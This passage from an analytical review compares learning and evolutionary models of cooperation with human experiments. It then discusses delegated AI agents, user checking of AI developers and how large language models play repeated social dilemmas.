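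*Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) then tested the idea on 200 students in Japan. Groups of four played 20 rounds of a donation game with b = 10 yen and c = 5 yen for each partner, and 20 rounds of a public goods game with r = 1.6. Half the students kept the same group throughout each game, and the other half changed groups every round. Cooperation was higher in fixed groups, unlike in the grid experiment with 400 students, and Horita and colleagues could not say why.

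They fitted four models to each of the four sets of data:

- Conditional cooperation depends only on what the others did in the last round.
- Moody conditional cooperation also depends on the player's own last action.
- The Bush–Mosteller model works as described above.
- The Roth–Erev model keeps a score for each action, based on the payoffs it has brought, and favours actions with high scores.

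The table gives the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable setting. Lower values are better, and only values in the same row are comparable.

| Game and groups | Conditional | Moody | Bush–Mosteller | Roth–Erev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation, fixed | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Donation, changing | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
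| Public goods, fixed | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods, changing | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

The learning models fitted best in three of the four cases, and the moody rule in the other. In the donation game with fixed groups, the best learning model gave the students' actual choices a typical probability of 61%, compared with 59% for the moody rule. With changing groups, the figures were 67% and 61%. Horita and colleagues reasonably conclude that the learning models are about as accurate as the moody rule. A third learning model, in which players keep changing their contribution in the same direction as long as this benefits them, did worse than the other four models in the public goods game.

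The details of the fit give less support to Ezaki and colleagues' explanation. The fitted aspiration level was below the lowest possible payoff, so every outcome satisfies the model's players and reinforces the action they took. In the earlier simulations, the moody pattern mostly disappeared under these conditions. Horita and colleagues report that simulations of their fitted models reproduced the pattern in their own data, but that pattern was different. Their students still responded to others' cooperation after defecting, though they cooperated less overall.

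Lasting differences between people could produce that lower level without any learning. Suppose that in every round, half the players cooperate with probability 80% and the other half with probability 20%. Players who have just cooperated then cooperate again 68% of the time, while those who have just defected cooperate 32% of the time, because most of them come from the less cooperative half. The learning models may have fitted well partly because they use each person's past choices, whereas the moody rule uses only the last round. This would explain why they fitted especially well in the donation game with changing groups, where the students hardly responded to others' behaviour. A fairer comparison would give the moody rule a separate baseline for each person.

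### Other rules that produce the same pattern

Cimini and Sánchez argued in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) that moody conditional cooperation is evolutionarily stable only if players update by reinforcement learning. Ezaki and colleagues objected that the earlier model had this behaviour built in, so it appeared whenever cooperation survived.

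Other models reproduce the behaviour without reinforcement learning. In *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* (2014), players sometimes copy others and sometimes choose strategically. They show the moody pattern only for a while, because the population usually ends up all cooperating or all defecting. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the Zaragoza data with players who weigh their own gain against conforming to what others do.

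The human data rule out some models. According to *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), plain tit-for-tat leads a network to full cooperation or full defection within a few rounds, but networks of people reach neither. Several quite different rules are still consistent with the data, so showing that one of them reproduces human behaviour does not establish that people use it.

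### Trust and fairness

Researchers have used Q-learning to explain trust and fairness too. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another. The investment grows, and the second player decides whether to return some of it. A purely selfish second player would return nothing, so a selfish investor who expected this would invest nothing. According to figures that Zheng and colleagues cite, people invest about 50% of their money on average, and their partners return about 37% of the gains.

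In Zheng and colleagues' Q-learning model, two players take turns in the two roles and keep separate Q-values for each. Trust becomes common if the players have a low learning rate and a high discount factor, because a player who betrays the other risks losing the other's future investments. Human behaviour is consistent with this in at least one respect, since experienced players trust each other much less in repeated games with a known final round than in games with no fixed end.

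The match with the figure of 50% is much looser. The model's players either trust or don't, so the model predicts how often they trust, while the human figure is how much people invest. An average of 50% could mean that everyone invests half, or that half the people invest everything and the rest nothing. The model also gives high or low trust depending on the learning rate and discount factor, so a modeller could choose settings to produce almost any average. To test the model properly, researchers would have to measure people's learning rates and discount factors in one task and use them to predict trust in another.

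The ultimatum game raises similar problems. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Selfish responders would accept any positive amount, but people usually offer 40–50%, and about half of responders reject offers below 20%. Zheng and colleagues describe Q-learners that choose a low, equal or generous share, both for the offer they make and for the least they will accept. Again, fairness becomes common when players have a low learning rate and a high discount factor. They first abandon combinations that lead to rejected offers, and then settle on either the equal split or the low offer.

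Patience can make it worthwhile to reject a low offer. Suppose the offer is 30% and the players swap roles every round. A responder who rejects it loses 0.3 now. If this persuades the partner to offer 50% from then on, the responder gains 0.2 every second round, which is worth 0.2γ²/(1 − γ²) in total. Rejecting is therefore better when γ is above about 0.77. At γ = 0.9, one of the values used in the model, the future gain is 0.85.

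The model explains how repeated bargaining could teach people to be fair. But the agents cannot offer 40%, and an equal split is one of only three options, so the modeller's choice of options partly determines how close the result is to human offers. People also reject low offers from strangers they will never meet again, even though they cannot gain from it later. They may bring habits from repeated dealings into the laboratory, or they may dislike unfairness. The average offer does not distinguish between these explanations.

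### Too many rounds, too little exploration

Many simulated learners need far more experience than any participant gets.

| Experiment or model | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Horita and colleagues' students | 20 per game |
| Traulsen and colleagues' students | 25 |
| Madrid and Zaragoza experiments | 47 and 52 |
| Ezaki and colleagues' aspiration learners | 25 |
| Son and colleagues' networked learners with partner choice | About 50,000 before cooperation became common |
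| Barfuss and Meylahn's learners, updating every round | About a million |
| Ku and colleagues' learners on a grid | Two million |

A person playing 50 rounds an hour would need 20,000 hours to play a million rounds. Aspiration learners don't need that many, which makes them a more plausible model of what happens during an experiment than the other learners.

Defenders of the slower models can argue that people come to the experiment with a lifetime of experience, and that the simulated rounds represent this earlier learning. The simulation would then predict how people behave when they enter the laboratory, but would not by itself explain why cooperation falls during the next 25 rounds. A modeller who wanted to explain that fall would have to put trained agents in the new game and compare their first 25 rounds with those of people.

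The models' exploration rates don't match people's behaviour either. Many of the Q-learners on grids used ε = 0.01, so they took their less-preferred action about once in 200 rounds. In a 50-round experiment, 78% of such agents would never try it. The students switched about a quarter of the time even when they had no example to copy. Some of these switches may have been deliberate attempts to exploit the neighbours or restore cooperation, but exploration at that rate would undermine some of the models' results. For example, win-stay, lose-shift is unstable between two Q-learners with the same b/c as in that experiment if either takes its less-preferred action more than about 12% of the time.

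### What do people pay attention to?

The information agents receive can matter as much as their learning rule. In the minority game, an odd number of people each decide whether to go to a bar, and those who make the less popular choice win. Zheng and colleagues describe early Q-learning models in which agents considered only their own past actions, and attendance kept fluctuating widely. In a later model, agents saw how many people had gone last time. They learned to divide themselves almost perfectly between the two choices when they explored moderately and valued both past experience and future rewards. Most settled on one choice, while a single agent kept switching, which benefited everyone else. These results exclude a settling-in period of 50,000 rounds.

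The experiments on cooperation have the same complication. The students Horita and colleagues studied saw the decisions and earnings of everyone in their group. The Bush–Mosteller and Roth–Erev models use only the player's own earnings, while the two conditional rules use the others' decisions and ignore earnings. A better fit may therefore reflect what people paid attention to, how they learned from it, or both. Hertz and colleagues suggest using human data to adjust the agents' attention and working memory as well as their rewards. This would make the models more realistic, but unless researchers measured attention separately, it would also make them easier to fit to almost any result.

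### An experiment to separate the explanations

*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* proposes controlling what players can see, or recording what they ask to see. A player who never looks at others' earnings cannot be copying the highest earner. This would help to distinguish imitation from learning, but not to tell whether players are learning or acting out of concern for others.

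That second distinction is hard to make in the standard public goods game because the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, so any mistake means contributing something and looks like generosity. Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* quotes work by Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues, who argue that a reluctance to make extreme choices can explain people's contributions even if they have no preference for helping others.

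An experiment could avoid both problems by changing the multiplier and the partners. One treatment would use Foster and colleagues' game with four players and r = 6, in which imitators drift towards free-riding even though contributing raises a player's own payoff. In another, the partners would be computer programs that replay contributions from earlier human groups, and the player would know that no other person benefits.

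| Treatment | Imitation of high earners | Payoff learning | Concern for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.6, human partners | Contributions fall | Contributions fall | Contributions fall if others free-ride |
| r = 6, human partners | Contributions fall | Contributions rise | Contributions stay high |
| r = 1.6, computer partners | Contributions fall | Contributions fall as with human partners | Contributions are low from the start |

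The first row is the usual experiment, in which all three explanations predict a decline. The experimenter would have to tell players that contributions help the group but not reveal the multiplier, since anyone who knew it could work out the selfish choice without learning. Most people probably combine several of these motives, so the analysis would have to fit the models to each person's decisions separately and then test them on rounds left out of the fitting.

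## What do the models say about populations that include AI systems?

The people in those experiments chose every action themselves. When people hand decisions to software, a strategy spreads when people adopt a program that uses it, and they may switch if other people's programs do better. Developers train the programs and can change every copy at once. A popular program will also often interact with identical copies of itself.

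These features can work against each other. Suppose agents meet at random to play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and one developer supplies 40% of them. If the developer switches all its copies from defecting to cooperating, each copy gives up 1 per encounter and receives 3 in the 40% of encounters that are with another copy, so its users gain 0.2 per encounter on average. The switch benefits them if the developer's market share is above c/b. But a user who then moves to a rival program that defects no longer gives up 1 per encounter, so users' choices may reverse the shift to cooperation.

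### Taking turns in an energy market

In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) model households whose programs schedule their appliances. In their example, two households each want to run a 5 kW appliance for the same ten hours. Electricity costs $5 per kWh when total demand is 5 kW or less, and $10 per kWh when it is higher. If both run their appliances at the preferred time, each pays $500. If one waits until the other has finished, each pays $250, but the one that waits also bears inconvenience worth $300. Its total cost is then $550, so it would rather not wait, even though waiting cuts the pair's total from $1,000 to $800. If they took turns waiting, they could average $400 each.

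Perera and colleagues first trained policy-gradient learners on price data from the Australian electricity market, with each learner minimising its own household's costs. With six households, the highest cost over 130 test days was more than double the highest cost under a central planner.

To find out why, they reduced the problem to a repeated game between two players. If both keep their preferred time, each loses 1. If only one moves, that player loses 1 + p, where p is between 0 and 1, and the other loses nothing. If both move, they collide again and each loses 2 + p. Moving therefore never reduces a player's own loss in a single round. Both moving is the worst outcome, so cooperation means taking turns to move.

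Two players alternate if each copies the other's last action and one of them starts by moving. The player who starts by moving loses 1 + p every second round. If γ > p, this is better than losing 1 every round. Perera and colleagues ran the replicator equation for two populations from 1,000 random starts, with p = 0.5 and three strategies: never move, keep the preferred time in the first round and then copy, and move in the first round and then copy. Most runs ended with everyone at the preferred time when γ was 0.51, but more runs ended in turn-taking when γ was 0.95.

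The difference comes from the payoffs. At γ = 0.51, moving first lowers a player's average discounted cost by less than 1% if the partner reciprocates, and raises it by about 25% if the partner never moves. At γ = 0.95, the reduction is 23% and the increase only 2.5%.

Perera and colleagues then gave the programs an extra reward for cooperation. A program gets this bonus if it accepted a higher cost than necessary, its own cost was still below its recent average, and the others' costs were below theirs. It can check these conditions from total demand and prices, without knowing what other households prefer. With the bonus, the replicator populations took turns even at γ = 0.51, which cut the average cost by about 25%. Policy-gradient learners with one appliance each also learned to alternate. With two appliances each, they reached the better of two equilibria more often.

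The learning results show that a designer can train agents to take turns, but they provide little evidence about what cost-minimising agents would do. When a learner qualified for the bonus, its reward gave 99% of the weight to the bonus and 1% to the household's actual costs. The bonus can also lead a program to help the other household while leaving its own user worse off, if that user is impatient. At γ = 0.2, a player who moves first has an average discounted cost of 1.25, compared with 1 for never moving.

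### When only some people delegate

Perera and colleagues tested partial adoption by giving the bonus to only one of the two populations. They did this only with the replicator equation, and they modelled the "humans" who did not adopt simply as a population with the ordinary costs. Adopters were more likely to move first, so non-adopters benefited more when γ was low. The following costs come from the study's payoff matrix at p = 0.5, assuming that a lone adopter always moves first.

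| Who delegates | Costs at γ = 0.51 | Costs at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, and both keep their preferred time | 1 each | 1 each |
| One | Adopter 0.99, non-adopter 0.51 | Adopter 0.77, non-adopter 0.73 |
| Both (average of the two roles) | 0.75 each | 0.75 each |

Perera and colleagues conclude that a user does better by adopting whether or not their partner adopts. The table supports this only when the partner has not adopted. If the partner has, a user at γ = 0.51 loses 0.51 by not adopting and 0.75 by adopting. Adoption is then a hawk-dove game, in which each user would prefer that the other adopt the cooperative program. At γ = 0.95, a user gains almost nothing by not adopting.

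The copying strategies are also fragile, because if one player misses a turn, both keep their preferred time from then on. The replicator equation leaves out such mistakes. General-purpose agents may have trouble alternating in the first place. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4-era models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in games that required coordination.

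### Trusting or checking AI systems

A person who adopts an AI system must also decide how closely to watch it. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check*, define trust as checking less often, and model a population of users and a population of developers. A user and a developer interact for ten rounds. Safe development costs the developer 0.5 per round, and an unsafe developer pays a penalty, set here at 0.1, whenever someone uses its system. Each check costs the user k. With the study's standard settings, the average payoffs per round are:

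| User's strategy | User, safe developer | User, unsafe developer | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Check every round and stop using an unsafe system | 4 − k | −0.08 − k | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| The same, but check only 25% of the time after three safe rounds | 4 − 0.475k | −0.08 − k | 3.5 | 0.39 |
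| The same, but check only 25% of the time after three unsafe rounds | 4 − k | −0.08 − 0.475k | 3.5 | 0.39 |

If all users adopt the AI system, a developer earns more by being safe as long as at least 11% of users check. When developers are safe, checking protects all users but burdens only those who do it. Checking is therefore a public good, and users have an incentive to leave it to others.

A penalty above 0.5 removes the need for checking, because unsafe development then earns less than safe development even when users never check. Bashir and colleagues prove that universal adoption of safe systems is stable under the replicator equation exactly when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. However, the state in which developers build unsafe systems and nobody adopts them is also stable whenever unsafe systems harm users. A penalty cannot move a market out of that state, because a safe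 developer without customers still pays for safety.

With the penalty at 0.1 and equal starting shares, the outcome of the replicator equation depended on the checking cost, k. When k was low, all developers became safe. At k = 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At k = 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned the technology. The safety at low k is probably metastable, because Bashir and colleagues' stability conditions rule out any stable state in which every developer is safe when the penalty is this low. Users who never check earn slightly more than the rest, so they should spread slowly until unsafe development again has the higher payoff.

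In a finite version with 100 users and 100 developers, agents copied others by the Fermi rule. The two strategies that check less often after a run of similar results were most common when the cost of checking was about 0.2 or less, and their presence increased adoption at every cost tested.

Bashir and colleagues also replaced the imitators with 100 Q-learners in each population, which chose among the same strategies with a learning rate α of 0.05 and an exploration rate ε of 0.01. With these learners, the collapse came at a higher checking cost, k = 2. At k = 1, many users had stopped checking, but enough still checked to keep most developers choosing the safe strategy. The collapse came at k = 1.5 when α was raised to 0.2, and at k = 1 when ε was also reduced to 0.001.

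Costly checking therefore undermines safety in both approaches, but they differ in how costly it has to be. Bashir and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, which keeps several user strategies in the population. Exploration may also produce some of the checking directly. At ε = 0.1, random choices alone make 6% of users follow a checking strategy in any encounter, over half of the 11% needed. In that version, 56% of developers were still safe at k = 2. Real users might not explore in this way, so the higher cost limit is less certain than the finding that costly checking undermines safety. The matching results are also weaker evidence than two independent studies would be, because both versions use the same payoffs and five user strategies.

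### What strategies do language models use?

The agents in these two studies are simple learners, but many agents now in use are large language models. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) worked out how five models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. They called the actions L and R to avoid familiar wording, and asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

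| Model | First round | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

The five models' strategies resemble ones theorists already knew. GPT-4o played grim trigger, and Gemini 2.5 Pro played a noisy version of win-stay, lose-shift. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver, which defects only after being exploited. Newer versions have since replaced all five models.

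Each of the five strategies is a Nash equilibrium against itself in a game that never ends. When the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama remained equilibria. Forgiver, for example, did not, because a player who always defects against it receives payoffs that alternate between 5 and 1. These average 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so any chance of the game ending early makes defecting slightly better.

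Forgiver nevertheless won 12 of 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies. Nearly all its opponents were willing to cooperate, so these wins do not show that it could resist defectors in an evolving population.

Some models responded to incentives more than others. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy even when the game had a 50% chance of ending after each round, while GPT-5 became less forgiving. In games with exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round, but the other four models never defected, although defecting in the last round always earns more.

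Wording had a larger effect. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to almost always defecting. In game theory this instruction changes nothing, because players are already assumed to have that goal. The instruction "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate unconditionally.

### Selection among language-model strategies

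*An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2024) describes an early evolutionary experiment in which the genes were written descriptions of a personality, and a language model turned each description into a strategy. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), language models played a donation game with reputations, and the agents with the highest earnings survived into the next generation. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not among those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Results varied considerably between runs, and all three models are now obsolete.

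A more common method is to have a model write a complete strategy in words and then turn it into code. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced it for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated it with four newer models. Later versions have since replaced those models too. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds, and their payoffs determined fitness in a Moran process with 12 agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a strategy of that type for every match.

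The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 runs. "Plain" prompts described the game openly, while "disguised" ones presented it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation. With errors, each action had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Model and prompt | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
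| Claude Sonnet 4.6, disguised | 5% | 28% | 32% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, disguised | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | 19% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, plain | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, disguised | 12% | 31% | 46% | 66% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

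Without errors, selection worked against aggression in every row, though only slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash with disguised prompts and an aggressive majority. The cooperative strategies retaliated, so with plain prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 1.89 per round against its cooperative ones, while the cooperative ones earned 2.98 against each other. Asking the model to criticise and improve its strategies raised the aggressive strategies' earnings against cooperative ones to 2.82, and aggression then took over in 23% of runs from an equal start, up from 2%.

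With errors, most results are close to what chance would produce, so errors seem to remove most of cooperation's advantage without giving aggression much of one. The experiment also provides little evidence about which attitude a model would choose, because the prompts assigned the attitudes.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups rather than pairs and directly modelled how users adopt LLMs. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies with collective aims and 512 with selfish aims for each of three 20-round games. In the first game, players contributed to a public good. In the second, they tried to prevent a disaster, which required half the group to contribute. In the third, they harvested a shared resource. In every generation, each of 512 simulated users played four games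 and then compared payoffs with another user. Under the Fermi rule, a user could copy the other's model and aim, but not the exact strategy. The table shows averages at the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare is measured from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
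| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups helped because some consisted entirely of collective users, who then earned more than users in other groups. In the public goods game, the dilemma was also harsher in large groups. The multiplier was always 2, so a contributor got back half of each unit contributed in a group of 4 but 3% in a group of 64. The result agrees with the group-size conditions for simple learners.

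Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each aim, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and these nearly always produced similar strategies. But the same aim produced different strategies in different models. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies typically cooperated only if all three partners had just cooperated, while for Claude's and GPT's one cooperating partner was enough.

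### Do the equations carry over?

The best argument for applying the equations to language models comes from how the models are trained. Geng and colleagues derived a replicator equation with an exploration term for actor-critic learning, a method that developers also use to train language models. In that equation, a trained habit only sets the starting probabilities of the actions. If a better action has an advantage of 1 and gets no help from exploration, its probability takes 6.9 units of time to rise from 0.1% to 50%, but only 2.2 units from 10%. A strong habit therefore delays learning, but the same equation still applies. However, the derivation assumes accurate values and a small set of states, while a language model's training covers an enormous range of situations, all handled by the same network.

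If users copy whoever earns more, the evolutionary equations work with any strategies whose payoffs researchers can measure, including those that a language model reached by reasoning in words. Language models respond to repetition roughly as theory predicts. The models that Pal and colleagues tested usually cooperated in repeated games, while *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas.

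The case against applying these models to AI systems is strongest for agents already in use. A Q-learner changes its behaviour only in response to rewards, but one sentence in a prompt can turn a language model from a cooperator into a defector while the payoffs stay the same. Language models can also change strategy by reasoning instead of learning slowly. In the orchard game described earlier, a Claude agent gave up restraint within five trials, while a simple learner would have needed far more experience to change as much.

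Updating a model also changes its behaviour more than a small mutation would. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. Over four generations of OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A developer that updates all its agents can therefore make a population jump from one basin of attraction to another. Adaptive dynamics rules out such jumps because it assumes that mutations are rare and small.

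The ranking of developers by how cooperative their models are may change over time or depend on the test. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found OpenAI's models cooperative and Google's aggressive in evolutionary tournaments, and Zúñiga Bolívar found similar results. The newest models Affonso tested showed nearly the reverse when they chose actions directly.

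The evolutionary equations are therefore more useful for these populations than the learning equations, as long as researchers measure the payoffs with the models and prompts people use. The learning equations give thresholds for γ or ε in simple learners, and these have no measured counterpart in a deployed language model. Measured payoffs, however, go out of date with each new model version, and they do not capture the influence of models that advise people without playing the game themselves. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) study one form of this influence. They collected 21 models' judgements of more than 40,000 fictional decisions and used an evolutionary model to explore how cooperation would develop among people who adopted the models' norms.
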